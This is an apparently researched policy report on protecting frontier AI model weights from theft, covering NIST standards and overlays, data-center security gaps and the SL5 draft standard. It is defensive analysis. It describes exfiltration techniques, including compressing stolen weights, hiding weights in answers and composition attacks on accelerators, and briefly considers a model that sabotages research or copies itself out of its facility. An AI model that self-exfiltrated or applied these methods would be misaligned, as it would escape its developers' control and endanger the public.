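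Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and better models are helping attackers. Companies are also making it harder to misuse a model, or train a copy from its answers, through ordinary accounts, which makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

### Does competition give companies enough reason?

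One argument holds that AI developers already have strong reasons to protect their weights and know their own systems better than NIST does. A frontier model is among its developer's most valuable assets. A rival who steals it avoids the expense of developing it, and customers may leave a company that cannot keep secrets. Anthropic's record gives the argument some support, since no law required its ASL-3 protections and the company adopted them before it was sure the model needed them.

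The usual reply is that the developer bears only part of the harm from a theft, since a thief can use the model against people unconnected with the company. Economists call the harm to those people an externality. For the public, a safeguard that costs C a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by p pays for itself if C is less than p times everyone's losses, but the company counts only its own.

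Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and a safeguard costing $50 million a year would cut the yearly risk of theft from 5 percent to 3 percent. The safeguard would save the developer an expected $20 million a year, less than it costs, but would save society as a whole an expected $220 million. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the public loss, but the developer saves less than society does whenever a theft harms outsiders and the developer doesn't have to compensate them.

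Competition can also discourage security directly. Anthropic concedes that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and argues that if careful developers pause to build protections while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Google DeepMind similarly says that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all the relevant developers adopt them. If only one company pays for SL4, it slows its own researchers, and a spy may still steal a similar model from another company.

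AI companies probably have the strongest incentive to protect their weights from criminals and commercial rivals, who could sell the model or compete for customers. They have less incentive to guard against an intelligence agency that uses a stolen model in secret, since they might never lose a sale. The published commitments largely fit this pattern, because their firm promises don't cover targeted attacks by states. This doesn't prove that incentives are the cause, since defenses against states are also much harder to build, and even a company with perfect incentives might not have them in 2026.

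Even if companies have too little incentive to protect their weights, a mandatory standard is only one remedy. Thiergart suggested giving companies cheaper power or exemptions from building rules once they reach a certain security level, and having intelligence agencies test their defenses. The January 2025 leasing order had offered a similar deal.

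## 2025 to early 2026: how NIST chooses standards, and where existing ones fall short

Whether the government requires developers to protect their weights or pays them to, it needs a standard for what counts as protected. The January 2025 leasing clause, the AI Action Plan and section 1513 all relied heavily on NIST for this, but NIST had written nothing specifically for frontier training clusters. In April 2025, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) noted in *SAFE-AI*, a framework from the nonprofit research organization MITRE, that NIST had not yet revised its catalog of controls for systems that use AI. Lee (2025) found in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* that policymakers had mostly treated AI data centers like any others, with no separate security requirements.

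### A legal preference for standards that industry writes

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be illegal or impractical. These bodies are mostly private organizations in which companies, users and officials agree on a text. Under Circular A-119 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), last revised in 2016, a qualifying body must be open to interested parties, keep any one interest from dominating, follow due process, hear appeals and reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. An agency that uses the government's own standard instead of a suitable consensus standard must report its reasons to OMB through NIST.

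For the leasing clause, this preference would have led NIST to consider ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, before its own SP 800-53. NIST could probably still have justified SP 800-53, because the act leaves room for judgment about what is practical. Agencies already have to follow SP 800-53, and its requirements are more specific.

Consensus bodies are also slow. An ISO standard commonly takes about three years, and developers replace their models several times in that period. NIST is trying to speed this up with "zero drafts". It publishes an outline, collects comments, expands the outline into a full text and gives it to a standards body as a starting point. According to a NIST presentation (2026), the agency had released two outlines by March 2026, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting datasets and models, but none on protecting weights.

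### From concept paper to final text

When no existing document fits, NIST usually writes a new one in public, which can take a long time. The roadmap for its Cyber AI Profile (NIST, 2025) begins with a concept paper and a public workshop, followed by working sessions with volunteers and a preliminary draft. NIST then plans a second workshop, an initial public draft, a third workshop and the final text, with a second public draft if needed. Outsiders can comment at almost every stage.

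The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 to AI. The framework lists results that a security program should achieve, under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A profile explains what those results mean for a particular industry or technology. This one has three parts, on securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI.

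The preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), published on December 16, 2025, gave each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 in each of its three parts. NIST received more than 1,400 comments, including many complaints that the priorities were unclear. By April 2026, NIST preferred to drop the priorities, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026). It argued that hospitals, shops and power companies have different priorities, that other profiles might rank the same outcomes differently, and that any ranking would soon be out of date.

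Those are good reasons for a document with such a broad audience. But a document that also has to suit a shop with a chatbot is less useful to a frontier developer, and because it sets no priorities, the developer has to work out which results matter most for protecting weights.

Some commenters also disagreed with NIST about whether AI needs different security. In many places the draft had only the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". NIST defended this approach by arguing, for example, that encrypting model weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. Some commenters answered that large language models have weaknesses that standard controls can't address, including weights that people can steal or extract.

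NIST is right about a file on a disk, since the same encryption works for weights and payroll records. The example doesn't cover a training run, in which thousands of chips hold the weights unencrypted and the cluster keeps writing new copies. NIST now prefers to say that it identified "no AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations". This is clearer, but it would be wrong if NIST applied it to weights in use.

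NIST had planned to release the initial public draft of the project, now called the Cyber SI Profile, during 2026, but in November its status was still "Reviewing Comments". Such delays are not unusual. NIST published the second draft of a similar profile for chip factories in December 2026, 22 months after the first. It removed the tables that ranked importance from that profile too (NIST, 2026).

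### What the existing documents cover

Anyone who had to choose standards for a frontier training site in 2025 had plenty of candidates.

| Document | What it covers | Main shortcoming for frontier weights |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, high baseline | Federal systems whose failure would do severe harm | Leaves out some of the most relevant controls in its own catalog |
| SP 800-171 | Secrecy of sensitive but unclassified government information held by outsiders | A commercial model's weights are usually not government information |
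| SP 800-172 | Extra protection for such information against skilled, persistent attackers | Same limit |
| SP 800-161 | Risks from suppliers and their products | Deals with how weights might become exposed through suppliers, not with access to them |
| SP 800-218 and 800-218A | Secure software development, extended to AI models in 800-218A | Gives good practices but no measurable limits |
| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Results for a whole security program | Doesn't prescribe how to achieve them |
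| FedRAMP High | Cloud services that agencies use for their most sensitive unclassified data | Covers the service, which may not include the cluster that trained the model |
| Defense Department Impact Level 6 | Cloud systems for classified information up to Secret | Commercial weights are not normally classified |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organization manages information security | The organization chooses which parts of its business to include |
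| SOC 2 | An accountant's report on a service company's controls | The company largely designs the controls that the accountant checks |

SP 800-53 is the most complete of these standards. It dates from 2005, and MSSP Alert reported that NIST removed the word "federal" from the title in the current revision to encourage non-federal users. The latest release, from August 2025, added three entries on software logs, finding the causes of failures and designing systems to survive attacks, according to NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). All three could help a training cluster, but none is specific to AI.

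NIST's catalog includes an enhancement called "Prevent Exfiltration", SC-7(10), but none of NIST's baselines require it. A system can therefore meet every requirement of the high baseline without a control specifically against copying data out. FedRAMP High builds on that baseline and adds the enhancement, as Cloudaware's *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration (H)* shows, which makes it a better starting point for protecting weights from theft.

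*Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), the current edition of SP 800-171, covers only confidentiality. A contractor could meet its requirements and still have weak defenses against someone who shuts off the cooling. SP 800-172 goes further, and its 2021 edition includes dual authorization for critical operations, which would stop an administrator from copying a model alone.

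Impact Level 6 comes closest to the physical protection that RAND wanted against attacks by states. It requires separate infrastructure, a connection to the military's Secret network and staff with security clearances. A developer could apply some of these requirements to its own weights. But many AI researchers are foreign citizens who could not easily get a clearance, and a company cannot classify its own product as a government secret.

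Thousands of companies use the two commercial standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, and auditors know them well. The 2022 edition of ISO 27001 lists 93 controls, but a company can omit any it considers irrelevant if it gives a reason. A developer could also get its customer service platform certified without including its training cluster. A SOC 2 report must cover security, and may also cover availability, confidentiality and two other subjects. Neither standard tests a company against a particular class of attacker, so neither corresponds to a RAND level.

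The think tank IFP (2025) proposed making federal assistance for the most advanced AI infrastructure conditional on adapted versions of existing standards, including FedRAMP High, NIST publications and Level 3 of CMMC, the Defense Department's certification for suppliers. This would be quicker than waiting for a new standard, since assessors for these programs already exist. The adaptations would matter a great deal, though, because CMMC Level 3 takes 24 requirements from SP 800-172 but leaves out dual authorization, the requirement that would most hinder a bribed engineer.

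### Two documents that do mention weights

SP 800-218A, which NIST published in July 2024, includes a practice for protecting weights from unauthorized access and changes. It advises developers to keep weights separate from training data, monitor them, and consider encryption, approval by several people, and networks with no outside connection. RAND recommended many of the same measures. However, SP 800-218A leaves developers to decide how many approvals are enough and which models need an isolated network.

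The other document is NIST AI 800-1, AISI's draft guidelines on misuse. The first draft, from July 2024, listed managing the risks of model theft as one of its objectives. The January 2025 version kept the idea that protection should match the danger a theft would add.

AI 800-1 helps a developer decide how much protection a model needs, SP 800-218A suggests measures, and SP 800-53 has the detailed controls and a procedure for checking them. A useful guideline would connect all three, so that a developer who concluded that a theft would be catastrophic could look up the appropriate controls. NIST has proposed part of that, but AI 800-1 was still a draft in October 2026.

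### The Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis

In February 2026, *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, examined why existing standards fit AI data centers badly. It surveyed widely used ones, including SP 800-53, SP 800-171, the Cybersecurity Framework, ISO 27001, SOC 2 and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. It looked for assumptions that fail in a training cluster, such as those about where a defender can inspect traffic, block it or see what is happening.

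The think tank limited the analysis to data centers that train frontier models and have one owner and one tenant, and it tried not to depend on any one maker's hardware. The narrow scope keeps the problem manageable but leaves out some common arrangements, such as Anthropic's use of other companies' machines.

The main finding was that nobody had designed the common standards for AI training. The think tank did not call them wrong, and considered many of their controls essential in ordinary data centers. Its six gaps concern:

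- traffic between machines inside the cluster
- the management network
- specialized hardware and firmware from a few suppliers, which leaves buyers with little bargaining power
- checkpoints
- detecting an attack and responding to it
- physical security, including signals that leak from equipment

Detection and response fall short partly because security teams have established terms and procedures for ransomware, but not for a poisoned checkpoint or a sabotaged training run. If an alarm suggests that someone has tampered with one server, stopping the run wastes expensive computing time, while continuing may spread the damage into every later checkpoint. Unless someone has decided in advance who can stop the run and on what evidence, the team will have to decide during the attack.

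The analysis compares documents rather than testing defenses in a working cluster, so it cannot show how often these gaps lead to a breach. Its claims about traffic and checkpoints are still strong, because they follow from how large training runs work.

### Why the perimeter misses most of the traffic

Network engineers call traffic that enters or leaves a data center north-south, and traffic between machines inside it east-west. An ordinary company puts firewalls at the edge of its network, and often between departments, to inspect traffic against a set of rules. This works when the valuable traffic passes through a few points at speeds the firewalls can handle.

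In training, most of the traffic is east-west, because the chips exchange partial results. Meta gave each of the roughly 16,000 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B a network link of 400 gigabits a second. Together these links could carry about 6,400 terabits a second. If one firewall could inspect a terabit a second, which is fast, Meta would have needed about 6,400 of them to inspect all the traffic at full load.

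Firewalls would also slow training. The chips regularly have to wait for one another, so a delay on one link can hold up a large part of the cluster. The chips also write directly into one another's memory, bypassing the operating system, where security software normally runs.

Suppose an intruder controls one machine in the cluster and can request data from the others. At 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, the full 810-gigabyte model could reach that machine in about 16 seconds over one link out of 16,000. The transfer could also look normal, since training software often moves pieces of the weights between machines. A firewall at the network's edge would not detect it because the data would still be inside the building.

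The thief still has to get the file out, so limits on outgoing data remain valuable. But the defender has only one chance to notice the theft at the perimeter, and it comes at the last step.

The practical alternative to inspecting every message is to control which machines can communicate and count how much data they exchange. A switch can block traffic between two training jobs without slowing the network, but it can't detect whether a permitted machine is using the weights for training or collecting them for a thief.

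### A checkpoint is a backup and a copy

Meta's 419 interruptions in 54 days averaged about one every three hours. If a cluster saves a checkpoint every half hour, an interruption destroys about 15 minutes of work on average. Saving every six hours would raise the average loss to three hours, and the run might barely advance between failures. Training at this scale therefore requires frequent checkpoints.

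For a model of Llama's size, a checkpoint with the full training state is roughly 5.7 terabytes, at a typical 14 bytes per weight. A cluster that saved one every half hour would write about 2,600 in 54 days. It would normally delete most of them, but while a checkpoint exists, a person with access to storage can copy its files without touching the chips.

Existing standards treat backups mainly as insurance against loss. The moderate and high baselines in SP 800-53 require storing them at an alternate site with equivalent protection. This is sensible for tax records, but it means a frontier developer must keep a copy of its model in a second building. The catalog also has an optional enhancement that requires two people to approve deleting a backup. No similar enhancement specifically covers copying one, so an overlay would have to use the general enhancement for dual authorization.

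Quickly deleting old checkpoints leaves less for a thief to find, but a developer who discovers that someone poisoned the training data a month ago needs a checkpoint from before the attack. One compromise is to keep a few older checkpoints offline, encrypted and digitally signed, and delete the rest on a schedule. The gap analysis recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system, with strict access controls and checks for tampering, but it does not settle how many checkpoints to keep.

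The think tank takes the same approach in its other recommendations. It says operators should start from NIST's high baseline and record where a training cluster needs a substitute for an ordinary control. They should also protect the management network as strictly as the systems that control everyone's passwords, and prepare response plans for stolen weights, poisoned checkpoints and manipulated data. For the longer term, it recommends setting standards mainly through overlays and profiles, since organizations and auditors already know the documents these build on.

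### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST had begun a set of such overlays six months earlier, when it published a concept paper for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) on August 14, 2025. The proposed overlays cover five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the developer overlay as a mapping from SP 800-53 to the practices in SP 800-218A and draft AI 800-1, "resources pending". This overlay matters most for weights, and it would provide much of the missing connection between the three documents.

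The project has moved slowly.

| Date | Plan or event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | NIST publishes the concept paper and aims for a first public draft in early fiscal 2026, which began that October |
| January 2026 | NIST publishes an annotated outline for predictive AI and moves the first draft to between April and June |
| October 20, 2026 | NIST renames the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) |
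| 2027 | Target for finishing all volumes, if resources allow |

On the day of the renaming, the newest overlay document on NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* was still the January outline. The developer overlay, planned as report 8605C, was still only a proposal and comes after those for predictive and generative AI. NIST explained that even a finished overlay will be voluntary, and that companies can use as much or as little of it as they like.

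In its January outline, NIST (2026) starts with its own taxonomy of attacks on AI, matches each attack to controls in SP 800-53, and sets aside the controls an organization should already have. It then adapts the rest to the specific use case. The outline works through 11 controls and names 48 more that NIST may include. Dual authorization is not among them, although NIST says the list is incomplete.

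Two of the choices would be a problem if NIST applied them to developers. One is the assumption that an AI system has moderate impact, which is reasonable for many business tools but not for a frontier model. The withdrawn diffusion rule told operators to rate model weights as high impact. NIST asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it.

The taxonomy also mostly covers attacks specific to machine learning, such as poisoning data or querying a model to extract confidential information. Stealing an administrator's password to copy a checkpoint is an ordinary attack. If NIST starts only from AI-specific attacks, it may miss the most likely ways to lose the weights. In November 2026, NIST released a draft update of the taxonomy that concentrates on AI agents, with comments open until December 18 (NIST, 2026).

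Kressel and colleagues' framework offers a partial remedy. It divides a system into its surroundings (networks, computers and storage), software, model and data, so that an organization can work out how a control applies to each. Limiting what leaves a network then becomes a separate task from limiting what a model reveals in its answers, even if one catalog entry covers both.

### One control, from the catalog to a training cluster

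Control SC-7, on boundary protection, shows how much an overlay has to do. The catalog text, reproduced in FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection*, requires an organization to monitor and control communications at the system's outer connections and at key points inside. The organization must also put publicly accessible parts on physically or logically separate subnetworks, and connect to outside systems only through devices that protect the boundary, such as firewalls.

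STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists SC-7 in the low, moderate and high baselines, so it applies equally to a town library's website and a frontier cluster. The organization decides which internal points are "key", so someone thinking only of the data center's perimeter might list only the internet connection.

The more specific enhancement SC-7(10) requires an organization to prevent exfiltration and to test for it as often as the organization chooses. In a discussion quoted in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*, NIST suggests disconnecting outside links except when someone needs them and watching for unusual volumes or types of traffic. Anthropic applies this idea by limiting outgoing data.

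NIST adapted this enhancement in its January outline, but for predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. It applied the enhancement to deployment and maintenance but not to training, reasoning that a leak during training may do less harm and that ordinary IT methods may prevent it. The guidance therefore focuses on users who extract information through a model's answers. This reasoning fails for a frontier developer because a late training checkpoint is nearly the finished product.

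An overlay for a frontier training cluster could instead fill in the control as follows. The numbers are illustrative and based on Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights a thief could compress to about 203 gigabytes.

| Part of the control | What the catalog leaves open | A version for training |
|---|---|---|
| Key internal points | Which ones count | Links between the accelerator fabric, checkpoint storage, the management network and researchers' logins |
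| Separation of public parts | Physical or logical | Physical: no machine that serves the public shares a network with training |
| Outside connections | The design of the boundary | A short list of approved links, with everything else blocked |
| Preventing exfiltration | The method | A hard cap of 2 gigabytes a year on routine data leaving through all links together |
| Testing | How often | Every three months and after each major network change |
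| Traffic inside the fabric | Not addressed separately | Allow only machines in the same job to communicate, and count the data each one receives |

The cap comes from RAND's suggestion of less than 1 percent of the weights a year. Two gigabytes a year is about 5.5 megabytes a day, enough for charts and short reports but not for the detailed logs that researchers normally want. A developer could keep those logs inside and have people work on them there. If this proved too slow, the overlay could allow more data through a reviewed channel, but each increase would shorten the time a thief needs to steal the weights.

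The finished model still has to leave the cluster to reach customers, so the overlay would need a separate route for full copies. That route would require approval from two people, an encrypted destination and a record that neither of them can edit.

An auditor could test this version in a way the catalog text does not allow. The developer would create a fake model of realistic size, and testers with an engineer's credentials would try to get it out in one large transfer, then in a slow one, then in many small ones from different accounts. They would also try to collect the whole fake model on one machine inside the cluster, to see whether anyone noticed. A developer whose written policy passed a document review could still fail all four tests.

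Boundary protection alone needed six choices, and the high baseline has about 370 entries, though many would need little or no change.

### NIST's own plan for data centers

In March 2026 NIST presented a plan for meeting the AI Action Plan's call for high-security data center standards. NIST would hold a workshop, look for gaps in existing standards, draft a baseline with add-ons for higher security, and publish an overlay that uses SP 800-53 and the Cybersecurity Framework. It would also hold listening sessions with AI companies and think tanks. The presentation gave no dates for these steps.

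NIST wanted to balance security against construction speed, staff convenience and ease of upgrading equipment. A baseline with add-ons suits that aim because a company could start with measures that don't require rebuilding and add stricter ones later. This approach would also let NIST distinguish a data center that trains small business models from one that a foreign intelligence service is likely to attack. NIST did not explain what would trigger the add-ons or which attackers they should stop.

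NIST planned to draw on its security guidance for supercomputers, which, like AI training clusters, join thousands of processors with a fast internal network. SP 800-223, from 2024, divides a supercomputer into areas for user access, management, computing and storage, and a related overlay adapts 60 security controls. (The presentation cites the overlay as SP 800-224, which is about authenticating messages; NIST probably meant SP 800-234.) A supercomputer is a better model for a training cluster than an ordinary office network is, and the four areas match the places where a cluster keeps or exposes its weights.

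But the supercomputer overlay starts from the moderate baseline, and its designers had to accommodate research centers that serve many outside scientists. A frontier cluster has fewer users, and the model weights it stores are far more valuable. NIST can reuse much of the overlay's description of the machine, but it has to reconsider how much protection the machine needs.

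## March 2026: a draft standard against state attackers, its networks and chips

In March 2026, the month that NIST presented its plan for data centers, a private group published early requirements for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is an overlay on SP 800-53. The group chose this format because high-security organizations already use that catalog and can quickly see what the draft adds.

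Members of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025, wrote the draft. When it came out, the project's technical group had about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. A separate group of senior security executives advises on direction. The draft thanks the heads or deputy heads of security at OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind's former security chief, and Rob Joyce, who used to run cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA). It adds that these people do not necessarily endorse everything in it, so naming them does not commit their employers to anything.

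Version 0.1 covers only work that has to start years in advance, such as constructing buildings, getting security features into chips and assembling a vetted workforce. A company can't add a missing circuit to a finished chip, for example. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Later versions will add most of the ordinary controls, building on the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, so a company that met every requirement in version 0.1 would still be well short of SL5. The web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), is dated June 4 and has 43 controls from ten families.

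### The assumed attacker

The draft assumes an attacker in RAND's top class, OC5, with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. It protects more than weights, covering the confidentiality, integrity and availability of "covered models", of research and software that could help a rival build similar ones, and of the models' inputs and outputs. Each company decides which of its models are capable enough to be covered, so a company could avoid the whole standard by setting its threshold too high.

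The draft standard is meant mainly for a company whose models can almost do AI research on their own, on the assumption that such a company would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The network design depends on this assumption, because a model that serves no outside customers needs no outside connection.

The assumption also makes the schedule look late. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will probably not arrive before automated AI research unless something changes. Anthropic's earliest plausible date for automated AI research, early 2027, is at least a year before the Task Force's target for SL5.

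Thiergart and colleagues also treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the facility as an insider threat. Version 0.1 has no measures specifically against this, but many of its defenses would work against such a model as well as against a disloyal employee.

### From the outside world to the weights

The outermost part of the design is the SL5 Network, where the company develops, trains and internally runs its covered models. It is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network (SC-7). Nothing on it is open to the public, so the company can't serve customers from it. Researchers can still work from a city office that meets the same building rules as the data center. Outside data enters through a separate staging area, where the company screens it.

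The SL5 Network contains weight enclaves, which are isolated areas for the systems that directly handle protected weights (SC-7(21) and SC-32). Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings all happen there. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility. Less risky models and work that doesn't need the weights stay in the rest of the network.

An enclave runs only approved code (CM-7(5)). Developers test a program and sign it cryptographically before it enters, and the accelerators check the signature before running it (SI-7(15)). The draft bans interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command and sees the result at once, inside the enclave. RAND's bribed engineer could therefore no longer log in and type a command to copy the weights, and would have to hide the copying in a program that other people test.

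Reviewers could not keep up with a model that writes thousands of experiments a day. The draft therefore lets those experiments run on confined machines outside the enclaves without full human review. The model's weights stay in the enclave, and only its output leaves.

The SL5 Network can span several sites. Every link between sites needs at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers (SC-8(1) and SC-29). The second device encrypts the output of the first, so an attacker who knows a flaw in one still can't read the traffic. If each device had a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000. The real risk is probably higher, since two suppliers may buy the same component or make the same mistake.

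Each encryptor must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic hardware (SC-13). The draft says this may not be enough against a leading state. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that FIPS 140-3 was not explicitly written with state attackers in mind. The NSA certifies stronger devices, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

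### A cap on outgoing data

The last part of the network design is a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave (SC-7(10)). Hardware enforces the limit, so an intruder who controls every computer in the enclave still can't raise it. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, a thief can't have taken more than that, whatever method they used.

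Copying a model over a network link takes T = N × b / R seconds, where N is the number of weights, b is the number of bits per weight and R is the link's speed in bits per second. A model with one trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes 800 seconds (about 13 minutes) at 10 gigabits per second, or 8 million seconds (about 93 days) at 1 megabit per second.

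A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights first. Developers already compress models to run them cheaply, but they stop before the model becomes slow or inaccurate. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After repair, its accuracy on a general knowledge test had fallen by only 1.6 percent.

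They also found signs that larger models compress better, and suggested that a model with 70 billion weights might compress to 0.1 bits per weight. For that model, they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test whether the compressed model still worked.

| Bits per weight | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (one byte) | 13 minutes | 93 days |
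| 4 | 7 minutes | 46 days |
| 1.15 (tested on a small model) | 2 minutes | 13 days |
| 0.1 (speculative) | 10 seconds | 28 hours |

The shorter time also makes detection less likely. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance p of catching the thief each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 1 percent, a 93-day theft succeeds about 39 percent of the time and a 13-day theft about 87 percent.

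A company can respond by lowering the cap. RAND's limit for SL5 was 50 gigabytes a month, or about 150 kilobits per second. At that speed, the trillion-weight model would take 20 months to copy at one byte per weight, but only about three months at 1.15 bits per weight.

The draft gives no figure for the cap. It tells companies to set one according to model size and their own view of the threat, so two companies could both comply with caps that differ by a factor of a hundred. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists the cap as unsettled. An auditor would need at least a minimum copying time and an assumption about how far a thief could compress the weights.

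A low cap also restricts legitimate work. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of its model as researchers, and each writes 50 tokens a second. As plain text, that is about 1.6 megabits per second, which exceeds the 1-megabit cap. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting the model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting a less capable model outside do the rest. If nine-tenths of the text were reasoning, deleting it would cut the traffic to 0.16 megabits per second.

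Defenders can use compression too. Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, reduced chatbot text to about a tenth of its size without losing anything. A company that compressed its text this way could send the same amount under a cap of 100 kilobits per second instead of 1 megabit. At that lower cap, a thief would need 133 days to steal the weights, even if they were compressed to 1.15 bits. So far, compression seems to favor the defender, though better methods for compressing weights could reverse that.

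Rinberg and colleagues also tested a much narrower channel, in which only ten bits had to leave the stronger model. A weak model attempted a problem, asked the stronger one ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and then revised it. The ten bits were a poor substitute for access to the stronger model. Among problems that the stronger model could solve, the weak model corrected 23 to 72 percent of its mistakes on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. On the easier tests, it often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so checking its own work accounted for much of the gain.

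An intruder could also hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. The cap limits this too, since hidden data counts toward the total. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a checker that reruns the model with the same random seed and looks for answers that differ from what the model should have produced. This complements a cap, which gives the security team weeks to notice the theft.

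Like RAND's limits, the cap does little to protect training methods, although the draft lists research among the things it protects. A company has to rely on the air gap and its staff to keep those methods secret.

### What the accelerators have to do

Each accelerator chip works on unencrypted weights and sits in a host, an ordinary computer that gives it work and moves its data. A secure network is therefore not enough if an attacker controls the host. The draft requires the accelerator to protect the weights even when an attacker has taken over the host, tapped the cables or physically attacked the chip.

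| Feature | Controls | What the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | SC-28(3), IA-3 | The chip holds a secret key from the factory, which the host can't read, and uses it to prove its identity and which firmware it is running |
| Memory isolation | SC-49 | The accelerator decides who can read its memory, and the host can't overrule it |
| Encrypted interconnects | SC-8(1) | Accelerators encrypt all the data they send one another |
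| Signed firmware and code | SI-7(9), SI-7(10), SI-7(15) | The chip checks signatures when it starts and before it runs a program |
| Tamper protection | SR-9, SR-9(1) | The chip resists or detects physical attack wherever it holds unencrypted data, and may erase its secrets |

These features amount to a strict form of confidential computing, which RAND's experts favored in 2024. The chip first proves that it is genuine and runs approved firmware. The owner then sends it encrypted weights. The chip blocks the host from the relevant memory, decrypts the weights, does the calculation and encrypts the result before it restores the host's access.

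Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which came out before the draft, offer some of this. But their memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the host's main processor, so an attacker who breaks into that area may be able to defeat the chips' protections too. Thiergart and colleagues also note that chip makers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks. An agency with 1,000 specialists and access to one rack would probably try a physical attack early.

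Commercial chips also lack a defense against what the draft calls composition attacks. One approved program might copy numbers from one part of memory to another, and a second might send the contents of an output area to the host. Each is harmless alone, but a hostile host could use the first to copy the weights into the output area and the second to retrieve them. One remedy is for the firmware to accept programs only in an approved order, which a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC demonstrated. Another is to merge many small steps into one larger program that experts have checked for leaks. The draft leaves open whether either would work for training, or for research into a model's internal workings, where the steps change constantly.

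Under the draft, companies are to write these features into their accelerator contracts (SA-4) and negotiate before the maker sends the final design to the factory. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that developing tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years. If development began when their paper was published in July 2026, it would finish between early 2028 and mid-2030, so the chips could miss the Task Force's target.

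Confidential computing also slows the chips down, though less than people once feared. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with and without the protection on one server with eight Blackwell chips. With the protection on, running trained models was about 1 to 3 percent slower with well-configured software and 30 to 40 percent slower with some standard setups. Training was 10 to 13 percent slower because the chips had to encrypt everything they exchanged.

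At two dollars per chip per hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips that lost the same share of its output would lose around half a million dollars a day. That may be an underestimate, because Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing company, did not measure traffic between servers, which is heavy in a frontier training run. They also assumed that the protection works. The 10 to 13 percent loss therefore comes from protection weaker than the draft requires.

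### Tying weights to approved hardware

Related work in 2026 tries to make a stolen file useless by letting only approved machines decrypt it. In September the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers who run their models on a customer's computers. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. The customer's machine requests a one-time challenge from a key server and returns signed evidence of its hardware and the software it is running. The server releases the key to that machine only after checking that the signatures are valid and have not been revoked.

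OPAQUE reported that the exchange worked on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Its public demonstration doesn't confirm this, because it uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key, and none of its 91 tests checks a real accelerator's signature. Even if the exchange works as reported, the server can't distinguish the real machine from that of an attacker who has physically extracted the signing key from an approved chip. The standard therefore depends on tamper protection that current chips lack.

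*Tessera* (2026) describes a stricter version for small chips outside data centers. The developer encrypts the weights with a key that only one device can unlock, and only for one approved application. This design suits a finished model on a small chip better than a training cluster, where thousands of chips share weights that change every few seconds.

Gekker and colleagues favor a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights, does all the calculations with them and accepts only a few commands. RAND called for something similar at SL5 in 2024. Today's confidential-computing systems rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one may expose the weights. The module would have far fewer parts to check, but it would have to hold the equivalent of a whole accelerator, and Gekker and colleagues expect a finished product to take several more years. It also would not stop customers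 from training an imitation on the model's answers.

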